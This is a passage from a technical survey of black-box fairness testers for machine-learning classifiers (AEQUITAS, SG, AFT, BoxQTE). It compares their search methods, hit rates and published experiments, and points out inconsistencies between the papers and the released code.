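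Udeshi and colleagues recommend the random variant when computing power is limited, because it does less work per unit of time. In their timings, however, it was the slowest of the three variants on every model.

Researchers report much better results with later methods than with AEQUITAS. Zhang and colleagues found that on tabular data their method, ADF, generated about 24 times as many discriminatory inputs for neural networks as AEQUITAS did, but ADF uses gradients, so it needs access to the model's internals. *Explanation-Guided Fairness Testing through Genetic Algorithm* (2022) presents ExpGA, which works with any type of model. Its average success rate on tabular data was 49 percent, also higher than that of AEQUITAS.

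### Hit rates and the share of the input space

Of the inputs that AEQUITAS selected to test Fair SVM, 70.32 percent were discriminatory, but Udeshi and colleagues estimate that only 3.86 percent of all possible inputs are.

AEQUITAS estimates the share of inputs that are discriminatory by uniform sampling, much as Themis does. It calculates the share in a sample of 1,000 inputs, repeats this many times and averages the results. The average stabilized after about 400 repetitions. Averaging 400 samples of 1,000 gives the same estimate as one sample of 400,000, so the repetition only increases the sample size.

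Only the smaller of the two numbers can be used to compare models. Fair SVM's estimated share is 3.86 percent, nearly 12 times the plain SVM's 0.33 percent. As in the Themis experiments, a model built for fairness discriminated between otherwise identical people more often than a standard one did.

### Were repeats counted?

Udeshi and colleagues give the size of the input domain as 10⁶. If that is right, a share of 3.86 percent means that Fair SVM has only about 38,600 discriminatory inputs. Yet the fully-directed search generated 357,375 inputs, of which 70.32 percent, or about 251,000, are counted as discriminatory. The figures for most of the other models conflict in the same way.

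| Model | Estimated share of input space | Discriminatory inputs possible in a domain of 10⁶ | Hits from fully-directed search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair SVM | 3.86% | 38,600 | 251,300 |
| SVM | 0.33% | 3,300 | 1,200 |
| Neural network | 0.39% | 3,900 | 4,100 |
| Random forest | 8.84% | 88,400 | 99,000 |
| Decision tree | 0.48% | 4,800 | 16,500 |
| Ensemble | 7.73% | 77,300 | 206,700 |

The excess is within the uncertainty of the estimate for the neural network, but not for the other four models. The same question applies to the timings, because they measure how long it took to find 10,000 discriminatory inputs even in the three models that could contain fewer than 5,000.

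Either the search counted some inputs more than once or the domain was larger than stated. Counting repeats would badly inflate the hit rates, since a search could raise its rate by alternating between two known cases.

The released code suggests that the domain was larger. The program *Aequitas_Fully_Directed_Sklearn.py* stores tested inputs and hits in sets, which ignore duplicates. It starts from a profile of 13 values, including 73 and 26. If each attribute can take only the whole numbers from 0 to its value in this profile, there are already about 96 million possible inputs. Fair SVM would then have about 3.7 million discriminatory inputs, and 251,000 distinct hits would be unsurprising. This explanation assumes that the released code counts inputs the same way as the code behind the published results. The program for Fair SVM is a separate file.

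### Differences between the paper and the code

The code also makes it unclear why the fully-directed variant performed better. The classifiers return +1 or −1. To decide whether a step succeeded, *Aequitas_Fully_Directed_Sklearn.py* adds the two outputs from the pair check and takes the absolute value. For a discriminatory profile the outputs differ, so the result is 0, which Python treats as false. For a fair profile the result is 2, which Python treats as true. The program therefore rewards steps that fail and penalises steps that succeed, the opposite of the rule in the paper. The semi-directed program, *Aequitas_Semi_Directed_Sklearn.py*, correctly rewards steps that succeed.

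The search with a reversed reward may come out ahead because both programs take their steps through basinhopping, a SciPy optimisation routine that looks for low values of a function. After a step to a worse point, the routine often returns to the previous one, so the search doesn't always continue from failed points, as the paper says it does. With the default settings, the chance of accepting a worse point is e raised to minus the increase in the function's value. A step from a discriminatory profile to a fair one raises the value by 1 in the semi-directed program, which accepts it 37 percent of the time, and by 2 in the fully-directed program, which accepts it only 14 percent of the time. The fully-directed search therefore stays closer to known discriminatory profiles.

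If these programs produced the published results, part of the 1.9-fold gain from guidance may have come from this tendency to turn back rather than from learning which attributes and directions to choose. Rerunning the same search with the reward corrected would show whether it did.

The routine also wastes queries. After each step, it tries to estimate a slope by increasing each of the 13 attributes by a tiny fraction, but the program rounds these increases away. It therefore runs the same pair check 14 times, plus once more to update the probabilities, making about 30 queries per step when two would be enough. On a local computer this only adds running time, but with a paid service it would multiply the bill by 15. The reported hit rates do not reflect the repeated queries because the program counts each distinct profile once.

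In both programs, a step can also change gender. The pair check already tries both genders, so such a step tests the same profile again. In the semi-directed program, this happens on one step in 13.

### Retraining on the results

Udeshi and colleagues also use the discriminatory inputs to make the models fairer. In the first round, they add a random selection of these inputs to the training data, equal to between 1 and 2 percent of its original size, and retrain the model. Then they estimate the new model's discriminatory share from fresh uniform draws. If the share has fallen, they try again with between 2 and 4 percent, then between 4 and 8, and so on. They stop when a round brings no improvement and keep the best model. Adding all the inputs at once would risk making the training data less representative of real people.

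| Model | Discriminatory share before | Share after | Reduction | Inputs added, as a share of training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair SVM | 3.86% | 2.89% | 25% | 15.6% |
| SVM | 0.33% | 0.12% | 64% | 26.9% |
| Neural network | 0.39% | 0.28% | 30% | 23.7% |
| Random forest | 8.84% | 6.68% | 24% | 32.4% |
| Decision tree | 0.48% | 0.027% | 94% | 10.6% |
| Ensemble | 7.73% | 6.06% | 22% | 28.3% |

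The average reduction was 43.2 percent, or 33 percent without the decision tree. The result for the plain SVM is uncertain, because its 95 percent confidence interval was 0.14 to 0.51 percent before retraining and 0.09 to 0.14 percent after. The estimates come from uniform draws over the whole input space, so the reductions apply beyond the neighbourhoods that AEQUITAS searched.

The retraining procedure guarantees only that the estimated share of discriminatory inputs will not go up, because it returns the original model if the first round brings no improvement. The paper nevertheless describes it as guaranteed to reduce discrimination. The procedure also requires the training data and the ability to retrain the model, which an outside tester usually doesn't have.

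It also requires a correct label for each invented person, which the pair check does not supply. Udeshi and colleagues suggest taking a majority vote among several classifiers but do not address the problem further. If those classifiers were trained on the same biased records, their vote may repeat the bias.

They also report no accuracy figures for the retrained models. A model that predicts a low income for everyone has no discriminatory inputs, so reducing the share of discriminatory inputs is an improvement only if the model still predicts income about as well as before.

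## Symbolic execution over surrogate decision trees in SG

Symbolic Generation (SG) fits a small decision tree around each input it tests and uses that tree to choose the next inputs. Its search comes from symbolic execution, a technique for testing ordinary programs. Agarwal and colleagues at IBM Research in India described the method in their 2018 preprint without naming it, and the name comes from later papers. AEQUITAS, by contrast, keeps one set of probabilities for the whole input space, so what it learns at one seed can misdirect its search at another.

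### Symbolic execution

Agarwal and colleagues explain the technique with a small program, which fits into four lines:

```
z = x + y
if z > 0:   p = x − y
otherwise:  p = x + 2y
return 1 if p > 0, otherwise 0
```

The program checks two conditions, so an input can take four paths through it. Symbolic execution finds an input for each path:

1. Run the program on any input, such as x = 2 and y = 3. The first condition holds and the second fails. In terms of the inputs, x + y > 0 and x − y ≤ 0. This list of conditions is the path constraint.
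2. Negate the last condition, which gives x + y > 0 and x − y > 0. Pass this to a constraint solver, a program that looks for values that meet a set of conditions. It returns x = 3 and y = 2.
3. Negate the first condition, which gives x + y ≤ 0. The solver returns x = −2 and y = 1. The program now computes p as x + 2y, which is 0, so the second condition fails.
4. Negate that condition, which gives x + y ≤ 0 and x + 2y > 0. The solver returns x = −2 and y = 2.

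Four runs cover all four paths. If x and y were drawn at random between −10 and 10, only about one draw in 16 would follow the last path. If the program contained a condition such as x = 7,391, random draws might never satisfy it, but a solver would find the value at once.

The tester has to be able to read the program's conditions, however, and a black-box model doesn't reveal any. (Some researchers run symbolic execution on a neural network itself, which requires its weights.)

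### From a program's path to a tree's path

SG gets its conditions from LIME, which fits a simple model to the tested model's outputs for many altered versions of one input. LIME gives more weight to versions closer to the original (SLDS-LMU, *LIME and Neighborhood*). According to LIME's documentation, the simple model is normally linear, so it adds up a few weighted attributes. SG instead fits a decision tree and treats the conditions on the input's path through the tree like conditions in a program.

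Agarwal and colleagues list four differences between a path in the decision tree and an execution path in a program. The tree's path only approximates how the model reaches its decision. It omits conditions that don't affect the answer, which reduces the work needed for the search. Each of its conditions has a confidence, which a program's conditions don't. It also isn't repeatable, because LIME starts afresh every time and may produce different conditions for the same input.

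The preprint gives no formula for confidence. One common measure for trees is the share of samples at a branch that have the majority answer, but with two possible answers that share is always at least 0.5, which is above both of SG's thresholds (0.2 and 0.3). A measure of importance would fit better, since Agarwal and colleagues expect that negating a low-confidence condition will seldom change the model's behaviour. Anyone who rebuilds SG has to choose a measure. Zhang and colleagues wrote their own version of SG because IBM's code was not public.

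### The algorithm

SG keeps its candidate inputs in a priority queue, which always returns the highest-ranked one first. It works as follows:

1. Sort the training records into four clusters of similar people, using a standard method called k-means. Add records to the queue as seeds, taking one from each cluster in turn.
2. Take the first input from the queue and run a pair check on it.
3. Run LIME around this input, fit a tree to the answers and find the input's path.
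4. If the input is discriminatory, start a directed search. For each condition with confidence below 0.2, write a new path constraint that negates this condition and keeps all the others.
5. Whatever the pair check found, also run an undirected search. Go down the path from the top and stop at the first condition with confidence below 0.3. For each condition before that point, write a new path constraint that keeps the conditions above it, negates the condition itself and drops everything below.
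6. Discard any path constraint that has come up before. Solve the others and add the resulting inputs to the queue.
7. Go back to step 2, until the number of tests reaches a limit or the queue is empty.

Neither search negates conditions on protected attributes, since the pair check already varies those.

The directed search, SG's local phase, negates low-confidence conditions. Such a condition matters little to the model, so the model should treat an input on the other side of it much like the original, and so still discriminate. The undirected search instead negates the conditions that matter most, to reach regions where the model behaves differently.

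Inputs from the directed search come first in the queue, then training records, then inputs from the undirected search. This order strongly affects the results.

### One step of each search on the loan model

For applicants of gender 0, the boundary of the loan model is the diagonal line where income and savings add up to 12. A tree splits on one attribute at a time, so it can only approximate a diagonal with a staircase of vertical and horizontal cuts. A small tree might split both attributes at 6 and predict a loan only if both are at least 6. This tree is right for 88 of the 100 profiles and wrongly predicts a refusal for the other 12, such as income 9 and savings 3. Those 12 profiles all lie close to the boundary, with sums between 12 and 14. A tree without errors would need at least 15 leaves for gender 0 alone.

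Suppose SG takes a training record with gender 0, income 3 and savings 2. The model refuses this applicant as either gender, so the pair check finds nothing. The path through the tree is gender 0, income below 6, savings below 6, refusal. If both of the unprotected conditions have high confidence, the undirected search writes two new path constraints:

- It negates the income condition and drops the savings condition below it, which leaves income of at least 6 and any savings. Of the 40 profiles that fit, 12 are discriminatory.
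- It keeps income below 6 and negates the savings condition. Of the 24 profiles that fit, 12 are discriminatory.

In the region where the search started, only 3 of the 36 profiles are discriminatory, so both steps lead somewhere better.

Now suppose SG takes another discriminatory instance on the same path, an applicant of gender 0 with income 5 and savings 5. LIME fits a new tree here, so the confidences may differ, and this time the income condition has a confidence below 0.2. The directed search negates that condition but keeps savings below 6. Of the 24 profiles that fit, 12 are discriminatory, so keeping the savings condition raises the chance of finding one from 30 to 50 percent.

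That is still below the 68 percent for an unguided step of one point from a random discriminatory profile, because the solver may return any profile that meets the conditions, including income 9 and savings 5, which is far from the band. A solver that changed as little as possible would return income 6 and savings 5, which is discriminatory. How far the solver moves may matter as much as which condition SG negates, but Agarwal and colleagues do not say which of the valid profiles their solver returns.

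### Results on logistic regression

Agarwal and colleagues compared SG with Themis on eight datasets. Some have more than one protected attribute, so there were 12 comparisons. The model was always a logistic regression with default settings, and the limit was 1,000 tests.

SG's developers found that Themis's published code produced duplicate tests and included them in its results, so they changed the code to remove them. Duplicates do no harm when estimating a rate, because independent draws can repeat, but they distort a count of distinct discriminatory inputs, which is what this comparison measures. Without duplicates, Themis had only 680 tests for car rentals and 598 for the modified credit data, so hit rates are fairer to compare than totals.

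| Dataset and protected attribute | Themis, hits / tests | SG, hits / tests | Themis, hit rate | SG, hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit, gender | 166 / 999 | 598 / 1,000 | 16.6% | 59.8% |
| German credit, age | 90 / 999 | 359 / 1,000 | 9.0% | 35.9% |
| Adult income, race | 70 / 999 | 175 / 1,000 | 7.0% | 17.5% |
| Adult income, sex | 1 / 990 | 462 / 1,000 | 0.1% | 46.2% |
| Fraud detection, age | 3 / 999 | 0 / 656 | 0.3% | 0% |
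| Car rentals, gender | 198 / 680 | 801 / 1,000 | 29.1% | 80.1% |
| Modified credit, gender | 44 / 598 | 420 / 1,000 | 7.4% | 42.0% |
| Modified census, race | 57 / 999 | 609 / 1,000 | 5.7% | 60.9% |
| Modified census, sex | 7 / 999 | 176 / 1,000 | 0.7% | 17.6% |
| Bank marketing, age | 0 / 999 | 1 / 1,000 | 0% | 0.1% |
| US executions, race | 2 / 999 | 6 / 1,000 | 0.2% | 0.6% |
| US executions, sex | 8 / 999 | 31 / 1,000 | 0.8% | 3.1% |

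SG's average hit rate was 30.3 percent, 4.7 times Themis's 6.4 percent. (The abstract's "3.72 times more" is the same ratio minus one.) SG's rate was at least 17.5 percent in eight comparisons and at most 3.1 percent in the other four. SG had one hit to Themis's none on bank marketing, and six to two on executions by race, but these differences are small enough to be due to chance.

So is its one loss, on fraud detection, but that run also exposes a weakness in the design. The dataset has 1,100 records, more than the limit on tests, and training records rank above the undirected search. SG therefore went on testing records, none of which were discriminatory, and the directed search never had a hit to start from. (One table in the preprint gives 656 tests for this run and another gives 1,000, all of them training records. Neither has any hits.)

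### Which part of SG did the work

The directed search produced 3,575 of SG's 3,638 hits, or 98 percent. Another 59 were training records, and four came from the undirected search, which generated tests in only two of the 12 runs.

Those two runs were the ones on US executions. In each, SG tested 877 training records without finding a discriminatory instance, then turned to the undirected search, which found two. The directed search could then start, and it found 4 more for race and 29 more for sex. The undirected search thus contributed little mainly because it had the lowest priority, though it did not do well either when Agarwal and colleagues gave it top priority and switched off the directed search in a separate experiment. Its hit rate for age in the German credit data was 1.8 percent, below that of random draws. For car rentals it was 79 percent, the same as for training records. On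 the other two datasets, it generated only seven tests on one and four on the other, because few conditions had high enough confidence to be negated.

Agarwal and colleagues also varied the seeds and the symbolic search separately on four of the datasets. The table gives the hit rates.

| Dataset and protected attribute | Random draws only | Training records only | SG with random seeds | SG with training records |
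|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modified credit, gender | 5.0% | 11.2% | 31.0% | 42.0% |
| German credit, age | 4.6% | 7.0% | 36.5% | 35.9% |
| Modified census, sex | 1.0% | 4.0% | 19.5% | 17.6% |
| Car rentals, gender | 38.0% | 78.8% | 80.3% | 80.1% |
| Average | 12.2% | 25.3% | 41.8% | 43.9% |

Without the directed search, training records had twice the average hit rate of random draws. With it, the choice of seeds hardly mattered, and random seeds did slightly better on three of the four datasets. An outside tester without the training data would therefore lose little by using random seeds, although the usual version of LIME for tabular data also needs training data to decide which values to sample.

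(The random draws are hard to reconcile with the earlier comparison. For age in the German credit data, they had a hit rate of 4.6 percent here and 9.0 percent in Themis, a gap too large to be chance. The two programs may have allowed different ranges of values.)

These experiments show that searching near known cases raises the hit rate, but they don't show whether the trees help. Testing that would require a version of SG that changes a random attribute after each hit, like the random variant of AEQUITAS, and Agarwal and colleagues did not test one. With random seeds, SG's hit rate was 6.7 times that of random draws (the geometric mean over the four datasets). On other models, the ratio for AEQUITAS was 4.3 without guidance and about 8 with it. SG's ratio lies between the two, so local search alone might account for most of its gain.

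Logistic regression is also a poor test of SG's main idea. It scores every applicant with the same weighted sum, so by the formula in the previous section, the safest attribute to change is always the one with the smallest weight. One ranking of the attributes would work for the whole input space, so fitting a new tree around each input adds little. Zhang and colleagues argue that guidance specific to each input is more robust. This is more plausible for neural networks, where an attribute's influence can change from one input to the next.

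The hits may also lack variety. In the run on race in the modified census data, the first training record was discriminatory, and the other 999 tests were all derived from it. The run on gender in the German credit data used two training records. Neither run got as far as using a record from each of SG's four clusters. Since the directed search negates the conditions that matter least to the model, many of the 608 hits derived from the first census record may differ only slightly from it.

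Clustering did seem to help in a separate experiment on age in the German credit data, where 600 tests found 45 discriminatory instances with clusters and 35 without, but a difference of that size could easily be due to chance.

### How faithful and repeatable the trees are

An inaccurate tree can only misdirect the search, not cause a false alarm, because every hit has to pass a pair check.

Fitting a tree instead of LIME's usual linear model probably makes the surrogate more faithful. Li, Qiu and colleagues (2025) made the same substitution in *Tilia* and tested it on random forests trained on eight datasets. They measured fidelity with R², which is 1 if the surrogate matches the model's outputs exactly and 0 if it does no better than always predicting their average. The linear surrogates scored between 0.17 and 0.73, and the trees between 0.65 and 1.00. Their trees could be up to ten levels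 deep, with the depth chosen for each explanation, and the forests they approximated are themselves made of trees. SG's trees may do less well on a logistic regression, whose boundary is diagonal. A linear surrogate would suit that model and also show which way each attribute pushes the decision.

Even a surrogate that fits its samples well may describe the wrong region. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) tested LIME on data that three attributes divided into six regions, with different attributes mattering within each region. LIME identified the three dividing attributes but missed the local ones until the researchers narrowed the spread of its samples to a tenth. With a wide spread, SG would get similar conditions for every input and lose the advantage of fitting a separate tree to each.

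The explanations also vary from run to run. *S-LIME* (2021) reports that when LIME explained the same case in breast cancer data repeatedly, with 1,000 new samples each time, it did not always select the same five attributes. *Explainability Fact Sheets* (2019) traces this variation to the random sampling and, for tabular data, to an extra step where LIME sorts values into bands, samples the bands and converts the results back into values.

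Trees only partly solve this problem. Li and colleagues compared the important attributes across five runs, using a distance that is 0 when two runs agree completely and 1 when they have nothing in common. With trees, the average distance was at most 0.19 on datasets with up to nine attributes, but between 0.34 and 0.51 on those with 34 or more. On one dataset with 34 attributes, trees were less consistent than linear surrogates. The Adult and German credit tables have 13 and 20 attributes, so they fall between these two groups.

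This weakens SG's link to symbolic execution. A program's conditions stay the same, so a tester can mark each path as covered once an input follows it. SG keeps a list of the path constraints it has tried, but a new tree may split savings at 5 where the last one split it at 6. The two path constraints then count as different even though they cover nearly the same people. SG therefore can't measure how much of the model it has covered, and negating a condition may not lead to a new path, because the new input gets its own tree.

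### The queries that the limit leaves out

SG's limit of 1,000 tests doesn't include the queries that LIME makes. The pseudocode adds one to the counter for each input taken from the queue, but SG also runs LIME on each of these inputs, whether or not the pair check succeeds. Agarwal and colleagues don't state how many samples LIME used. The default is 5,000 in DIANNA, a software library that includes LIME's explainer for tabular data. At that setting, 1,000 tests would take about five million queries to build the trees and about 2,000 for the pair checks on gender.

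Themis could run 2.5 million pair checks with the same number of queries as SG. At its average hit rate of 6.4 percent, it would get about 160,000 hits, compared with SG's 303, although many would be repeats on a small table. SG finds 4.7 times as many cases per test, so it loses its advantage per query once LIME takes more than about seven samples. Seven samples are far too few to fit a useful tree. Even for sex in the Adult data, where SG does best relative to Themis, the advantage disappears at around 900 samples.

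This matters for a slow model or a paid service, but not much for a logistic regression on a local computer. Using fewer samples would make the trees less reliable. According to *BayLIME* (2020), the model's complexity accounts for most of LIME's running time, and limiting the queries is the best way to reduce it, but this makes repeated explanations even less consistent.

*Explanation-Guided Fairness Testing through Genetic Algorithm* attributes SG's slowness on complex models to the constraint solver. This is a fair criticism of symbolic execution in general, but the solver seems less likely to be the main problem in SG. Each condition in a tree normally compares one attribute with one number, so the solver only has to choose a value from a range for each attribute. Zhang and colleagues blame both the solver and the explainer, and their version of SG produced only three to six distinct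 inputs per second on neural networks.

### The 2019 version and the comparison with AEQUITAS

The conference version, *Black box fairness testing of machine learning models* (2019), keeps the combination of symbolic execution and local explanation. Its abstract claims good results against the "best-known benchmark systems", without figures, and it cites AEQUITAS, which the preprint did not. Two of SG's developers went on to work on a broader tool. Aggarwal, Shaikh and colleagues (2021), in *Testing Framework for Black-box AI Models*, describe a system that tests accuracy and robustness as well as fairness, on text and time series as well as tables, and report using it on industrial models. (The first name on both papers is the same person, whose surname the preprint spells Agarwal.)

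Zhang and colleagues credit the 2019 version with the observation that AEQUITAS often generates duplicates. In their own experiments, they let AEQUITAS draw 1,000 inputs in the global phase, or 600 for the credit data, and then take 1,000 local steps from each discriminatory input it found. For age in the census data, it found 101 such inputs, which should have produced about 102,000 inputs in total, but only 56,955 were distinct. Across six comparisons, an estimated 15 to 44 percent of the inputs were duplicates.

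They also compared how many discriminatory instances each tester found in the global phase, on neural networks with six layers.

| Dataset and protected attribute | AEQUITAS | SG |
|---|---|---|
| Census, age | 101 | 291 |
| Census, race | 95 | 139 |
| Census, gender | 37 | 54 |
| Bank marketing, age | 43 | 142 |
| German credit, age | 175 | 247 |
| German credit, gender | 47 | 87 |

SG found 1.9 times as many discriminatory inputs as AEQUITAS on average (geometric mean), but this is weak evidence that symbolic execution helps, because the difference in seeds could explain the whole gap. SG starts from training records and AEQUITAS from random draws. In IBM's own experiments without symbolic search, training records had about twice the hit rate of random draws.

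## Sampling the paths of a surrogate tree in AFT

*Approximation-guided Fairness Testing through Discriminatory Space Analysis* (Zhao, Toda and Kitamura, 2024) introduced AFT, which fits a decision tree to the model's outputs across the whole input space. AFT then searches the tree for profiles whose predicted output changes when only a protected attribute changes. SG fits a new tree around every input it tests, whereas AFT draws many test cases from one tree and needs no discriminatory seed to start from.

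### From a pair of paths to a test case

AFT needs only the model's labels and the valid range of each attribute. Its search runs in rounds, which *Fairness Invariants* outlines:

1. Draw random inputs within the valid ranges and run the model on them.
2. Fit a decision tree of up to 1,000 leaves that predicts the model's labels from all the attributes, including the protected ones.
3. Look for two paths that end in different labels but whose unprotected conditions a single profile can meet.
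4. Sample profiles that fit both paths, and give each profile the protected values that each path requires. This makes a pair of inputs.
5. Run the model on both inputs and save the pair if the answers differ.
6. Start again with new random inputs and a new tree, until the time runs out.

No input can reach two leaves of the same tree. If a profile meets the conditions on unprotected attributes along two paths, a condition on a protected attribute must separate the paths, so the tree predicts discrimination for that profile. A tree with 1,000 leaves has 499,500 pairs of paths, and comparing them takes no queries to the model under test. Checking a candidate takes two queries, even when the protected attribute has many values, because the paths already give the values to compare.

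The released code, toda-lab's *AFT*, saves all test cases in one folder and the confirmed pairs in another. Its sample output for the Adult data, with sex as the protected attribute, shows a wide-ranging search, as the first five pairs have five different values for each of age, education, occupation and native country. A local search would tend to return close neighbours one after another.

### One tree for all applicants

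Suppose AFT's first tree for the loan model splits on gender. For gender 0, it predicts a loan only if income and savings are both at least 6, as the tree in the previous section does. For gender 1, it predicts a refusal only if both are below 5. This tree correctly predicts the model's decision for 168 of the 200 inputs.

One path refuses a loan to applicants with gender 0, income of at least 6 and savings below 6. Another grants a loan to applicants with gender 1 and income of at least 5. The 24 profiles with income of at least 6 and savings below 6 meet both paths' conditions on income and savings, and 12 of them are discriminatory. Over all such pairs of paths, the tree predicts discrimination for 59 profiles, including all 27 that are truly discriminatory. Sampling from these 59 gives a hit rate of 46 percent, compared with 27 percent for random draws.

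A later tree might be more precise for gender 1, predicting a loan if income is below 5 and savings are at least 7, or if income is at least 5 and savings are at least 2. It is right for 176 inputs. It predicts discrimination for only 39 profiles, of which 21 are discriminatory, so the hit rate rises to 54 percent. But sampling this tree can no longer find the other six discriminatory profiles, such as income 4 and savings 5. AFT should therefore keep fitting new trees, since it can find these profiles only with one that splits in different places.

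SG's directed search did about as well in the same example, with a 50 percent chance of a hit. But it first had to find a discriminatory applicant, and it would fit another tree before its next step. If fitting a tree takes 5,000 queries, SG makes that many for every test, while AFT makes them once for all the test cases in a round.

AFT's tree is less accurate than SG's because it has to approximate the model everywhere, not just near one person. In a later paper, AFT's developers acknowledge that a single tree often fails to capture a complex model such as a deep neural network, and they suggest a surrogate made of many trees instead.

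AFT also depends on the tree splitting on a protected attribute. *Fairness Invariants* ran AFT for a single round on six small programs with known rules, and AFT found no discrimination in the three that made hiring decisions. In one of these, ethnicity affects an applicant's college rank, but the hiring rule uses only college rank and experience. The tree reproduced this rule almost perfectly, so a split on ethnicity was unnecessary. *Fairness Invariants* counts 2,250 of 30,000 applicants as victims of discrimination because it changes college rank along with ethnicity, but none of them are victims under the narrow definition that AFT uses.

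On two of the other programs, AFT found exactly 100 instances in each of ten runs, which suggests that one round has a fixed limit. These results are therefore weak evidence of what AFT finds when it runs for an hour.

### The developers' own evaluation

The released experiments cover 12 models: a logistic regression, a random forest, a decision tree and a neural network for each of the Adult, German credit and bank marketing tables. By default, each run lasts an hour and the program repeats it 30 times. Besides Themis, the code includes VBT, an earlier tester that also searches a surrogate tree.

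Zhao and colleagues report that AFT was 3.42 times as efficient as ExpGA, a black-box tester based on a genetic algorithm, and that the instances AFT found were 1.16 times as diverse. Half of the models tested were decision trees or random forests, which suit AFT well because they divide the input space with the same kind of cuts as its surrogate tree.

### One hour on tree ensembles

The same three researchers published a larger comparison in December 2025. In *Quantitative Verification of Fairness in Tree Ensembles*, Zhao, Toda and Kitamura (2025) compared AFT and three other black-box testers with their new method, BoxQTE, which uses a model's own trees to find every region where the model discriminates. The models were gradient-boosted ensembles, which add up the outputs of many small trees. Each had 50 trees, at most three levels deep. Each black-box tester ran with its default settings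 for an hour per model.

The table shows how many discriminatory instances each method found. BoxQTE also gives the true share of discriminatory inputs, which earlier comparisons could only estimate.

| Dataset and protected attribute | Discriminatory share | Themis | SG | ExpGA | AFT | BoxQTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, age | 0.36% | 91 | 309 | 6,801 | 94,328 | 1,000,000 |
| Bank marketing, age | 8.17% | 2,257 | 1,744 | 6,942 | 155,892 | 1,000,000 |
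| COMPAS, race | 2.85% | 1,140 | 98 | 105 | 15,754 | 31,658 |
| COMPAS, gender | 1.46% | 1,678 | 113 | 319 | 3,793 | 8,118 |
| German credit, age | 0.04% | 12 | 29 | 1,930 | 66 | 999,987 |
| German credit, gender | 2.19% | 2,455 | 649 | 45,311 | 142,362 | 999,997 |
| LSAC law students, race | 0.09% | 75 | 0 | 18,481 | 0 | 999,999 |
| Average of all ten tests | | 771 | 294 | 7,989 | 41,219 | 503,976 |

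(The paper labels the COMPAS and LSAC race rows "age". Its list of protected attributes for those datasets has only gender and race, however, and another of its tables gives the same running times under race.)

The average includes three more tests, on race and gender in the Adult data and gender in the LSAC data. No method found discrimination in these three, and BoxQTE established that none existed.

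AFT found five times as many instances as ExpGA on average and beat it on five of the seven models that discriminated. The two exceptions were the models with the lowest rates of discrimination. AFT found 66 instances for age in the credit data and none for race in the LSAC data, where even random draws found 75. This is to be expected from a tree trained to predict labels. If race changes the decision for fewer than one input in 1,000, splitting on race hardly improves the predictions, so the tree may never split on it.

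Better guidance can't fully explain AFT's lead elsewhere. On the bank data, AFT found 69 times as many instances as Themis. Random draws succeed 8.17 percent of the time there, so even a tester that never missed would have only 12 times the hit rate. The remaining factor of at least 5.6 must come from testing more candidates per hour.

Themis does seem to have run slowly. Its 2,257 hits at a hit rate of 8.17 percent imply that it tested about 27,600 profiles in the hour, or eight a second. For gender in the credit data, where a pair check takes only two queries, the same calculation gives 31 a second. A model of fifty shallow trees can process inputs much faster than that, so most of the hour probably went on overhead, such as passing inputs to the model one at a time.

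### Why SG found less than random sampling

In IBM's experiments, SG's average hit rate was 4.7 times that of Themis. Here it found fewer than half as many instances. The two results are compatible, because IBM gave both testers the same number of tests and Zhao and colleagues gave them the same amount of time:

hits per hour = tests per hour × hit rate

Even with 4.7 times the hit rate of Themis, SG finds fewer hits if it runs fewer than about a fifth as many tests. If SG had that advantage on the bank data, its hit rate would be 38 percent, and its 1,744 hits would have taken about 4,500 tests, or one test every 0.8 seconds. Themis checked six or seven profiles in that time. SG probably spent most of the 0.8 seconds fitting a new tree for each test.

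*MAFT* also describes SG as inefficient, but for deep neural networks. These ensembles were small, so the computation needed to fit so many trees appears to matter even for simple models.

SG did beat Themis on age in both the Adult and the credit data, where random draws rarely succeed and a higher hit rate matters more. On the LSAC data, where discrimination was also rare, SG found none. As in IBM's run on the fraud data, SG may have spent all its time on LSAC's 26,551 training records.

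### What a count of instances measures

Zhao and colleagues report that BoxQTE found on average 12.2 times as many instances as AFT, 63 times as many as ExpGA, 654 times as many as Themis and 1,714 times as many as SG. These ratios depend on how many instances they set BoxQTE to draw, which was 1,000,000. Once BoxQTE has identified the discriminatory regions, it can draw as many instances from them as the user wants.

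If BoxQTE had drawn 100,000 instances, it would have found only about 1.3 times as many as AFT; with ten million, it would have found about 120 times as many. Drawing ten million would have taken little extra time, since drawing a million took less than five seconds. The time BoxQTE needed to work out the regions, under four minutes for every model, is a better measure of what it achieved. However, this time is not directly comparable with the other testers' times, because they could not look inside the model.

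For age in the credit data, only 13 of BoxQTE's million draws were repeats. If the draws were uniform, this implies tens of billions of discriminatory inputs. The 1,930 that ExpGA found and the 66 that AFT found are both a negligible fraction of that, and neither count is enough to tell whether the tester explored one region of the input space or many.

AFT's count can be compared with the total for the COMPAS models, which had few enough discriminatory instances for BoxQTE to list them all (31,658 for race and 8,118 for gender). AFT found about half of them in each case, if both programs count in the same way. Some programs count pairs, and others count inputs or profiles. For example, if a model approves a profile at five ages and refuses it at four, that is one discriminatory profile, nine discriminatory inputs or 20 pairs.

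Counts are even less suitable for comparing models. ExpGA found 18,481 instances on the LSAC model and 6,942 on the bank model, although the bank model discriminated about 90 times as often. A count of zero also doesn't show that a model is free of discrimination. AFT and SG both reported zero instances for race in the Adult data, where the model never discriminated, and in the LSAC data, where the model had at least 999,999 discriminatory instances.

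A total also counts every instance equally, however serious it is. Akash, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Discrimination Clusters*, object that testers can produce hundreds of thousands of instances without showing a developer which to look at first. They rank instances by how many clearly different scores one profile can get as its protected attributes vary. On one income model they found 2,245 instances, but only about four reached the maximum of 19 different scores, so a tester that missed those would have almost the same total.

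A single confirmed pair is enough to establish that the model discriminates. A large number of pairs is also useful for retraining if the pairs are varied enough.

### How training conditions change the ranking

The one-hour comparison used one trained model for each dataset. An earlier study, *Contexts Matter* (Du and Chen, 2024), suggests that training the models differently could have changed which tester came out ahead. It reviewed 53 papers on fairness testing and found that 41 assumed ideal conditions, meaning that developers had tuned the model's hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate and the number of layers) and that the training data had neither selection bias nor label bias. Selection bias means that the way the data were collected makes them misrepresent how protected groups relate to outcomes. Label bias means that the recorded outcomes are themselves unfair.

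Du and Chen relaxed one assumption at a time, using ten settings for each. They trained neural networks on 12 datasets and tested them with AEQUITAS and two testers that use gradients, ADF and EIDIG. Each tester had a budget of 1,000, and they repeated every experiment 30 times. They also steered the searches with measures of test coverage, such as how many of the network's neurons the tests activate, so the testers did not run exactly as designed.

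The table shows how often the hit rate ranked better than under ideal conditions, out of 36 combinations of dataset and tester.

| Change in conditions | Combinations with a better hit rate |
|---|---|
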